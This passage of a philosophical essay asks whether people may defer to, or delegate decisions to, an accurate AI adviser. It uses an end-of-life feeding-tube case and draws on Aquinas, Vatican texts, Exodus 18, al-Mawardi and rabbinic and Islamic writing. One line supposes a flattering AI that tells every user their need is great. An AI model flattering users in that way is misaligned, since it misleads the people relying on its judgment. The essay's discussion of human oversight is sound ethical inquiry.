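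In the next article Aquinas says that following a mistaken conscience is blameless only if the person is not at fault for the mistake. A man who sleeps with another man's wife because he thinks he ought to is guilty, since he should have known God's law, but a man who honestly mistakes another woman for his wife is not. Aquinas adds that the first man isn't bound to do wrong whatever he chooses, because he can give up his error.

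This affects step 6. Suppose the daughter refuses the tube only because the system advised it, while still believing that refusing it would betray her father. She then acts against her conscience and does wrong, even if the system is right. But she hasn't deferred in the sense defined at the start, because she hasn't adopted the system's conclusion. If the prediction changes her mind, her conscience no longer forbids her to refuse the tube. Aquinas's teaching therefore rules out acting on advice she still thinks is wrong, but leaves her free to be persuaded by an adviser's record.

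It also gives her a reason to seek advice. If she had refused to hear the nurse or look at the prediction, and then wrongly ordered the tube, she couldn't excuse herself by saying she had followed her conscience, because the mistake would be partly her own fault.

Aquinas's examples suggest which questions he leaves most open to deference. The husband is mistaken about a fact, and people constantly have to rely on others for facts. The adulterer is mistaken about a basic moral rule, which Aquinas thinks he was bound to know. The daughter can accept the system's view of what her father would have chosen. But if she believes that withholding food from a dying man is always wrong, the system's good record at predicting patients' wishes gives her no reason to change that belief. She might still be mistaken, but she would have to learn that from another source. In *Epistemic Authority*, a review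 of Zagzebski's book, Baril makes the related point that working out one's own moral and religious beliefs may be part of living well. Zagzebski herself accepts that people can't get moral understanding just by taking an authority's word.

### Docility as a judgment of conscience

Conscience can require a person to defer. The daughter might reason that the question is what her father would have chosen, that the system has a good record on such questions, and that she knows nothing relevant that it has missed. She might conclude that she ought to follow its prediction. That conclusion is her own judgment about what to do, and on Aquinas's account she would do wrong to ignore it out of pride. Aristotle's advice to attend to the "undemonstrated assertions" of experienced people requires a similar judgment, since the listener has to decide who deserves that attention. Zagzebski, too, holds that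 believing on authority follows from governing oneself conscientiously.

A critic could say that this makes conscience too easy to satisfy, because a cult member could also decide conscientiously to believe whatever the leader says. Aquinas can reply that people are responsible for such decisions too. The cult member may be at fault for trusting someone without good grounds, and the daughter would be at fault if she trusted the system only because it spared her an argument with her brothers. In *Disputed Questions on Truth*, Aquinas says that a subordinate needn't judge his superior's command but must judge whether to carry it out. If someone under orders has that responsibility, someone who has only received advice has at least as much.

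Zagzebski's remarks about her own church suggest that a person can occasionally disagree with an authority and still regard it as one. A Catholic may conscientiously conclude that the Church is no more likely than she is to be right about some particular teaching, but if she does this very often, she weakens her belief that the Church is generally the better judge. Similarly, the daughter can overrule the system once because of what her father said in the car, but a doctor who overrules it for every third patient either doubts that it is the better adviser or is too confident in his own exceptions.

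The daughter can also test her exception by telling the system about the remark. If it then predicts that her father would have wanted the tube, the disagreement is over. If it still predicts a refusal, her case for overruling it is weaker, because it now has the information she was relying on. Her case may still hold, since the system's record may come from medical files, and it may be much worse at judging what a stubborn man meant by a remark in a car.

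## Who makes the decision after counsel is given

Suppose the daughter tells the system what her father said about his neighbour's tube, and it still predicts that he would have refused one. She thinks this over and concludes that the system is probably right. Someone still has to tell the doctors what to do. According to step 7 of the argument from seeking counsel, she may as well let the system tell them, since she would only be repeating its answer.

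### What an adviser can't supply

Aquinas would say that the daughter still has the most important part to do. He ranks command, the order she gives herself to act, above counsel and judgment. In *Of Prudence, Considered In Itself*, he explains that the will simply moves a person, whereas command also puts her actions in order, so he treats it as an act of reason. To act on "he would have refused" this week, the daughter has to tell the doctors, ask how they will keep him comfortable, and make sure her brothers arrive in time. Someone who takes good counsel and judges well but never gets this far has only imperfect prudence. Aquinas thinks this failing occurs only in the wicked, which seems harsh on people who are merely exhausted.

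In *Whether prudence is a virtue necessary to man?*, Aquinas reasons that advice can't replace prudence because the good of prudence lies in the person who acts, while the good of a craft lies in its product. A knife only has to cut well, and it doesn't matter how the cutler lived or what he was thinking. If all that mattered about the daughter's decision were whether her father got the treatment he would have chosen, the best predictor should make it, just as the best cutler should make the knife. Aquinas thinks a good life also requires her to choose well herself, which an adviser can't do for her.

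This argument gives her a reason to make the decision herself, but the reason concerns her own life, and her father has more at stake. If handing over the decision made him much more likely to get what he wanted, she would be rather self-absorbed to keep it for the sake of her own prudence. A Thomist can reply that she can accept the prediction and still give the order herself, which leaves her father no worse off. On this reading, the argument from command counts against delegating the decision but not against deferring to the prediction.

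Aquinas also says that nobody can properly apply one thing to another without knowing both. If the daughter signs the form that hands the decision to the system, she doesn't know what the prediction will be or what state her father will be in when it arrives. She has commanded the hospital to follow the system, and she is responsible for that command. But she hasn't made a judgment about her father's case, so she has none to apply to it.

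The Vatican's *Antiqua et nova* (2025), a note on AI and human intelligence, draws a similar contrast. It quotes Pope Francis, who said that a machine makes "a technical choice among several possibilities", using either fixed criteria or statistics, whereas humans "in their hearts are capable of deciding". The note treats only humans as moral agents, as Leo XIV later did in *Magnifica Humanitas*. People who use AI for a task and follow its results therefore remain responsible for the power they have delegated. The Vatican evidently expects people to delegate some things, but it asks that someone answer for each stage of the process and warns users against depending too heavily on AI for their decisions.

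Francis didn't explain what deciding in one's heart involves. He may have meant that a person accepts the consequences of a choice, as the daughter will when she faces her brothers at the funeral. The system only ranks two outcomes by probability. But Francis was contrasting what people and machines *can* do, and people don't always decide in this way. At the end of a long week in the hospital, the daughter could accept the prediction without thinking it over.

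### Approval in name only

Suppose a doctor signs off the system's predictions for patients who have no family, and has approved all four hundred so far. On paper she makes every decision, but the patients would have received the same treatment without her review. Her signature mainly gives the hospital someone to blame. If keeping a human in charge means only this, the difference between deferring and delegating is a formality, as step 7 implies.

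The four hundred signatures don't prove that the doctor's approval was empty. A teacher who works through a good pupil's sums may agree with every answer and still have checked them all. The doctor's approval was real if she would have refused a prediction that was clearly wrong for the patient. The hospital could test this by occasionally inserting such a prediction and blocking the order if she signs it. If she catches the error, she has been deciding all along, even though her decisions have matched the system's.

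It is hard to keep checking like this when the adviser is nearly always right. Someone in the doctor's position might reply that she can refuse, that she can ask for reasons, or that she or someone else sets the goal. Some of these replies hold up better than others as the adviser improves.

### The power to refuse

Suppose the doctor notices half of the system's mistakes and wrongly refuses one in a hundred of its correct answers. Each question has only two possible answers, so refusing a wrong answer leaves her with the right one.

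| System right on its own | Right after the doctor's refusals |
|---|---|
| 90% | 94.1% |
| 95% | 96.6% |
| 98% | 98.0% |
| 99% | 98.5% |
| 99.9% | 99.0% |

Her refusals help a lot at first, but they do more harm than good once the system is right slightly more than 98% of the time. She is as good at her job as before, but she has fewer mistakes to catch and more correct answers to refuse by accident. To stay useful, she would have to refuse only when she was extremely sure, which in practice is hardly ever.

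The power to refuse is valuable mainly as an alarm. The system's record describes the past, and a faulty update could ruin the system overnight. When the system is right 99% of the time, this doctor refuses about 1.5 predictions in every hundred. If its accuracy fell to 60%, she would refuse about 21. She would still miss half the mistakes, but she and her colleagues would notice that something had gone wrong and could turn the system off.

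An alarm of this kind works only if the doctor can still recognise a mistake. The AI Research Group for the Centre for Digital Culture (2025), made up of North American scholars who write for a Vatican department, describes in *Reclaiming Human Agency in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* how people lose skills they hand to machines. Travellers who rely on apps forget how to find their way, and students who let AI write their essays never learn to write one. Similarly, a doctor who has never had to work out what a silent patient would have wanted has not learned how to do it. She could keep in practice by reaching her own view in some cases before looking at the prediction.

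The daughter makes this decision only once, so she can't notice a rise in bad predictions. Her power to refuse depends on having information about her father that the system lacks, and she has already told it about the conversation in the car.

### Reasons and goals

Asking the system for its reasons can help the daughter understand its advice, which refusing the advice can't do. Suppose the system points out that her father twice turned down surgery and told his doctor that he dreaded ending up in a nursing home. The daughter can then see for herself why he would have refused the tube. When she tells the doctors, she is acting on a judgment she shares, which largely meets Aquinas's demand that a person's own reason direct what she does. Asking for reasons is still worthwhile when the system is more accurate, because even someone who is certain to get the right answer can want to understand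 it.

But the system may not have reasons she can follow. If it relies on thousands of weak patterns in other people's records, an honest explanation might be only that men like her father usually refuse. She would then still have to trust its track record. A convincing explanation may also have little to do with how the system reached its answer. Asking for reasons therefore helps most when she can check them, for example by ringing her father's doctor.

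Aquinas says that natural reason appoints the ends of the moral virtues, and prudence works out the means. Someone who chooses a worthy goal and hands everything else to an AI therefore keeps none of the work that belongs to prudence. This weakens the argument that setting the goal is the safest thing for people to keep. The reason given is that being good at finding means is no evidence of knowing what to aim at. The Vatican notes that AI systems ultimately pursue goals that humans assigned to them, though it worries that people may lose control as the systems learn more independently.

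Setting a goal also doesn't settle every decision about how to reach it. If the family decides that the father should be comfortable, someone still has to decide how much morphine to give him. A higher dose will ease his pain but may leave him asleep when his sons arrive, so whoever sets the dose also decides how much a last visit is worth. A good system would ask the family about this, but then the family is deciding about the means as well as the goal.

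This reply helps the daughter less than it would help most people, because the rule of substituted judgment has already set her goal. A man deciding whether to change jobs can set his own goal, such as being home by six, and an AI's record of accurate salary forecasts gives it no standing to tell him that he shouldn't want that.

### Moses and the judges

Some Jewish, Christian and Muslim texts allow people to hand decisions over to others. In Exodus 18, Moses sits all day judging the people's disputes. His father-in-law, Jethro, tells him that this is not right, according to Sefaria, because the work is too heavy for one man and will wear out both him and the people. Jethro advises him to appoint judges over groups of a thousand, a hundred, fifty and ten. In the translation in Scripture First's *Jethro's Advice*, the judges bring every great matter to Moses, but "any small matter they shall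 decide themselves". Moses would fully delegate these small matters, because the judges could settle them without him ever hearing of them.

This differs from the arrangement in step 7, though, because Moses hands decisions to people who are presumably less wise than he is, to save time. The story shows that a person may delegate for a good reason, but not that an adviser's superior insight is such a reason. In the paraphrase in Bible Gateway's *Exodus 18:19*, Jethro also says the judges must be competent, fear God, have integrity and be incorruptible. The last three qualities concern character, and an accurate system might not be incorruptible if its owner also runs nursing homes.

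Jethro tells Moses to keep the "great" matters, but when Moses puts the plan into practice, the judges bring him the "hard" ones. These aren't necessarily the same. Whether to switch off a ventilator is always a great question, even if it may be an easy one, and a tax return can be hard without being very important. If people kept the hard cases because the wisest judge should have them, a superior AI would take those cases and leave people the easy ones. If they kept the great cases, it wouldn't matter how good the AI was. The story doesn't settle this, because Moses could bring a case to God, an advantage that nobody deciding about a ventilator has.

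The plan also depends on judges who know when a case is beyond them, since they pass those cases up to Moses. An AI would need the same ability, and so would whoever decides which cases it gets.

Jethro, an outsider, leaves the decision about his plan to others, telling Moses to follow it if God so commands. Rashi, the medieval commentator, whose note appears in WideTorah's *Exodus 18:19*, takes Jethro's words "God be with thee" to mean that Moses should consult God about the advice. Moses then carries out everything Jethro suggested. A commentator in Sefaria's *You're Right and You're wrong* adds that Moses improved on the plan by appointing officers to enforce the judges' rulings.

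### Al-Mawardi's two viziers

The words "when thou hast decided" in Qur'an 3:159 seem to leave the decision with the leader, but Muslim jurists also let a leader delegate much of that authority. In *The Appointment of Wazirs (1/3)*, a chapter that Alukah published in English in 2014, the eleventh-century jurist al-Mawardi describes two kinds of vizier, or chief minister. He justifies the more powerful kind by a verse in which Moses asks God to make his brother Aaron his vizier and partner, reasoning that if a prophet may share his task, a caliph certainly may. He adds that a caliph can't manage everything alone, and that he makes fewer mistakes when a vizier protects him from his own weaknesses. That last reason is close to the case for letting a superior adviser decide.

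The vizier of delegation runs affairs on his own judgment, while the vizier of execution carries out the caliph's orders and brings him news, so the conditions for the two offices differ.

| | Vizier of delegation | Vizier of execution |
|---|---|---|
| Acts on | His own judgment | The caliph's decisions |
| Appointment | An explicit contract | Permission is enough |
| Status | A free Muslim | May be a slave or a non-Muslim |
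| Knowledge of Islamic law | Enough to reach rulings by *ijtihad* | Not necessary |
| Experience of war and taxation | Necessary | Not necessary |
| May judge cases, appoint officials, send armies and spend public money | Yes | No |

In *The Appointment of Wazirs (2/3)*, al-Mawardi says that the vizier of execution must be trustworthy, truthful and free of greed. He must have no quarrel with the people, and he needs a good memory, a quick mind and control of his passions. If he also takes part in making judgments, he needs practical experience. The vizier of delegation must meet every condition for being caliph except descent from a particular lineage.

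Even the vizier of delegation has limited authority. He must tell the caliph what he has done, and the caliph must inspect his work, approve what is right and correct what is wrong. The vizier can't name the caliph's successor, ask the community to release him from office as a caliph can, or dismiss anyone the caliph appointed. The caliph can reverse the vizier's appointments and military plans. But if the vizier has properly carried out a court judgment or handed property to its rightful owner, the caliph may not undo it.

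People who rely on inspection to keep an AI in check can't always wait until after it has acted. Later inspection works for an official who can be dismissed or an army that can turn round, but it is no use once a patient has died after the system withheld food. Where an act can't be undone, a person has to review the decision before it takes effect, or take great care over whom to trust with it.

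In *The Appointment of Wazirs (3/3)*, Al-Mawardi also discusses a case close to empty approval, in which two viziers may act only on what they agree about. If they disagree and one later becomes convinced, their joint act is valid. If one goes along with the other while each keeps his own opinion, the act is invalid, because a vizier may not carry out something he doesn't judge correct. Like Aquinas's teaching on conscience, this rule would stop the doctor from approving a prediction she privately thinks is wrong, but it would still allow the system's record to convince her.

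Al-Mawardi knew that authority could become nominal, and he mentions provinces where men had seized power in his own day and the caliph granted them jurisdiction. Lav (2025), in *Impaired Foundations, Perduring Law*, argues that al-Mawardi's concerns came more from the Shafi'i school of law than from any particular political project. If so, his conditions are better evidence of what jurists thought delegation requires than they would be if he had set them to save a weak caliph's dignity.

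Some current AI systems might already be able to do much of the work of a vizier of execution. The role doesn't require them to have a religion, and they can remember what people told them. A hospital would still have to test whether they are truthful, but nothing in the list of conditions clearly rules them out. The conditions for a vizier of delegation are harder to meet. A future AI could meet those about knowledge of law, war and taxation, at least in the sense of giving better answers than any minister. But the vizier must also be a free Muslim, and greater accuracy wouldn't give an AI that status. Al-Mawardi also bars women from the office, however experienced they are, so the daughter wouldn't qualify either.

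A modern reader could reject his rule about women and still see some point in requiring a delegate to be free. A company owns the hospital's system and can retrain it overnight, so if the daughter lets the system decide, she may really be letting the company decide. A better record on last year's patients wouldn't change that, but a different owner or strict limits on what the owner may change might.

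### Obeying without being less wise

In New Advent's *Question 104. Obedience*, Aquinas says he thinks people often have a duty to obey others because God has established an order in human affairs that puts some people in authority over others. The person in authority doesn't have to be wiser. A private who knows the ground better than his general must still obey him in matters of war. So even the wisest adviser has no claim to obedience unless it also has authority. A hospital could order its nurses to follow an AI's advice on doses, but the nurses would then be obeying the hospital.

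He also limits what a superior can command. A subject must disregard an order that conflicts with one from a higher authority, above all from God. A superior can't command the inner movements of anyone's will. People also don't have to obey one another in matters that concern the nature of the body, such as whether to marry or how to keep the body alive. Under that last rule, no general or employer could have settled the question of the feeding tube by giving her father an order.

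Aquinas says in the question on obedience that people who obey still act on their own counsel, as they do in everything else. In *Of The Subjective Parts Of Prudence*, he contrasts them with inanimate things, which move only because something else moves them. People under orders move themselves by free will, so they need a kind of prudence to obey well. He compares a ruler's prudence to that of a master craftsman and a subject's to that of a manual worker. For example, a bricklayer follows the architect's plan but still has to notice if the ground is wet. Aquinas's teaching on obedience therefore offers little support for step 7, because a person under orders still commands himself.

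Some later Catholic teaching is more demanding than anything in Aquinas's article on docility. Unam Sanctam Catholicam's *St. Ignatius Loyola on Perfect Obedience* (2015) summarises the three degrees of obedience taught by Ignatius, the sixteenth-century founder of the Jesuits. The lowest is to do what the superior commands, and the next is to want to do it. The highest, which he calls obedience of understanding, is to submit one's judgment and presume that the superior's is better. This last degree sounds much like the duty to defer in step 6.

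But for Ignatius, a Jesuit presumes that his superior judges better because of the superior's position, while in the argument from seeking counsel, the adviser's better judgment is the reason to follow the advice. Unlike the daughter, a Jesuit has also vowed to obey. Even with such a vow, Aquinas holds that members of religious orders are strictly required to obey only in what concerns their way of life. He considers obeying in all lawful things more perfect, and obeying in unlawful ones "indiscreet", by which he means wrong.

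### Settled law and new questions

Religious writers who discuss AI today mostly distinguish between passing on a settled rule of religious law and deciding a case. In *AI for Halacha* (August 2026), Daniel Mann, a rabbi who answers questions about practical Jewish law for an institute in Jerusalem, responds to a reader who asked whether it is wise to put such questions to AI. He allows that machines might one day surpass people in remembering, analysing and applying the law. He thinks people could then trust them where the law is clear and the asker has only forgotten it or can't work it out from what they know. Jews have always taken questions like that to a knowledgeable acquaintance. A new question, or one with conflicting factors or personal sensitivities, needs *p'sak*, a ruling, which he reserves for human scholars.

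Mann has a much lower opinion of the AI he has used, which he compares to a brilliant study partner who is new to the world of Torah. He asked three models which blessings to say over seven foods, and all three were right about the foods with one correct answer. For foods on which authorities disagree, the models' answers differed and varied in accuracy. These results are a reason for caution now, but his case for human rulings doesn't depend on them. He cites Deuteronomy 17:8–11, under which difficult cases go to the priests and the judge of the day, and adds that a God-fearing person who labours over an answer may receive help from Heaven.

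Deuteronomy is weak evidence by itself, because it names human judges at a time when nobody could have named any other kind. The story that Mann cites from the Talmud (Bava Metzia 59b) is much stronger evidence, because the rabbis in it had a better source available and refused it. Rabbi Eliezer disagreed with his colleagues about a point of law and called on Heaven to support him. In COJS's *Babylonian Talmud Bava Mezia 59a-b*, a heavenly voice asks why they argue with him when the law agrees with him "in all matters". Rabbi Joshua answers, "It is not in heaven." Rabbi Jeremiah later explains that the rabbis pay no attention to a heavenly voice because God gave the Torah at Sinai and wrote in it that people should follow the majority.

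The rabbis ruled against an adviser with a perfect record in its field, just after it had told them the answer. No improvement in AI could give it a stronger claim to be followed. In the story, then, the power to decide Jewish law doesn't depend on the ability to get it right, at least in the sense of agreeing with Heaven. An AI would likewise have no vote in a court of rabbis, even if it could predict exactly how the court would rule.

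The story supports keeping human judges where people need someone with authority to settle a matter, but it has little bearing on who should read a scan. Although the majority's ruling makes something the law in practice, no majority can make it true that the daughter's father would have refused the tube. A rabbi who ignored a heavenly voice about whether a patient was bleeding internally would be reckless.

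Broyde, in *AI and Jewish Law*, is less sure that *p'sak* must stay with humans. In 2023 he asked ChatGPT whether a priest in a same-sex marriage may give the priestly blessing, and gave it several legal sources that didn't address the question. It worked out that the sins most likely to disqualify a priest are those specific to priests, and it made a reasonable case for the opposite view when he asked. Without the sources, its answer was nearly worthless. Still, if a 2023 model could reason this well about a new question, the argument that new questions should be reserved for rabbis because AI can't answer them won't hold for long.

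Broyde thinks that whether AI can give *p'sak*, a ruling in Jewish law, depends on what *p'sak* is. If it means applying fixed rules to clear facts, AI will eventually be able to do it. But he favours the view of Rabbi David Cohen of Gvul Yavetz that whoever issues a ruling must take religious responsibility for it and find the right answer for the person asking. Jewish law allows people to rely on minority opinions in times of need, so two people with the same question may properly get different answers. Someone has to judge how great the need is, and Broyde says it shouldn't be the person asking, because nobody should be a judge in their own case. This is a good reason to let someone else decide, even if they are no wiser than the person asking. A flattering AI would be a poor judge of need, since it might tell every user that their need was great.

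Gil Student, another rabbi whom Broyde discusses, objects that only someone who belongs to the covenant and keeps the commandments can create a legal reality by issuing a ruling. Broyde compares this with machine-made matzah for Passover, which must be made with the right intention. Rabbis attribute that intention to the machine's operator, and Broyde suggests they could do the same for AI. But the operator of a matzah machine knows what it will produce. A rabbi who switches on an AI without knowing how it will rule is more like the daughter signing her form on the first day.

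Muslim writers draw a similar line for different reasons. AbuTaleb, Alkiek and colleagues (2026), in the Yaqeen Institute paper *Toward an Islamic Ethics and Fiqh of Artificial Intelligence*, distinguish transmitting an established ruling from issuing a fatwa, a scholar's answer to a particular question. They accept that an AI may transmit rulings, since even a child can do so by reading from a book, and that it may help scholars with research. They don't want it to issue fatwas on its own, derive new rulings, or apply general rules to someone's personal circumstances. They want AI to support people's moral reasoning rather than replace it, and to refer personal religious questions to a qualified scholar.

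Several of their reasons are limitations that later systems might overcome, such as misreading context and bias from mostly English training data. They also say that AI lacks consciousness and spiritual insight, but their best argument doesn't rely on this. They argue that *ijtihad* requires "accountable authorship", meaning that a scholar forms an intention, can explain how he reached his ruling, and is liable for it before God and the community. A future AI might explain its reasoning well enough to meet part of this requirement, but it is much harder to see how it could be liable. On their account of Islamic law, an AI can never count as the cause of a harm, so responsibility always falls on the people who design, supply or use it.

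A scholar could try to supply the missing liability by signing rulings written by an AI. Whether that would satisfy AbuTaleb and colleagues presumably depends on whether he had worked through the reasoning. If he signs fifty a day after a glance at each, he can't explain how he reached them, because the AI did the reasoning. AbuTaleb and colleagues warn that fluent answers make people reluctant to check them, which suggests that many such signatures would soon be worth little.

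Their rule is also hard on people who have no scholar to ask. They acknowledge that for some Muslims the practical alternative to AI is no guidance, but they class wider access as an improvement rather than a necessity, since a delayed fatwa seldom threatens anyone's faith. That is true of most questions, but it is little help to a family who must answer the doctors by Thursday. An AI that reported what several schools of law had already said about feeding tubes, and made clear that it wasn't ruling on their case, would be much better for them than no guidance.

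Under both Mann's rule and the Yaqeen paper's, the daughter has two questions for different advisers. She needs a human scholar to tell her whether her religion permits her to refuse the tube for a man in her father's condition, because the answer depends on conflicting duties and the details of his case. Peirats and Arteaga would similarly have people handle the exceptions. None of these rules forbids her to rely on the system's prediction of what her father would have chosen. The scholar may well want to see that prediction before he rules, and he would then have to decide how far to trust it.
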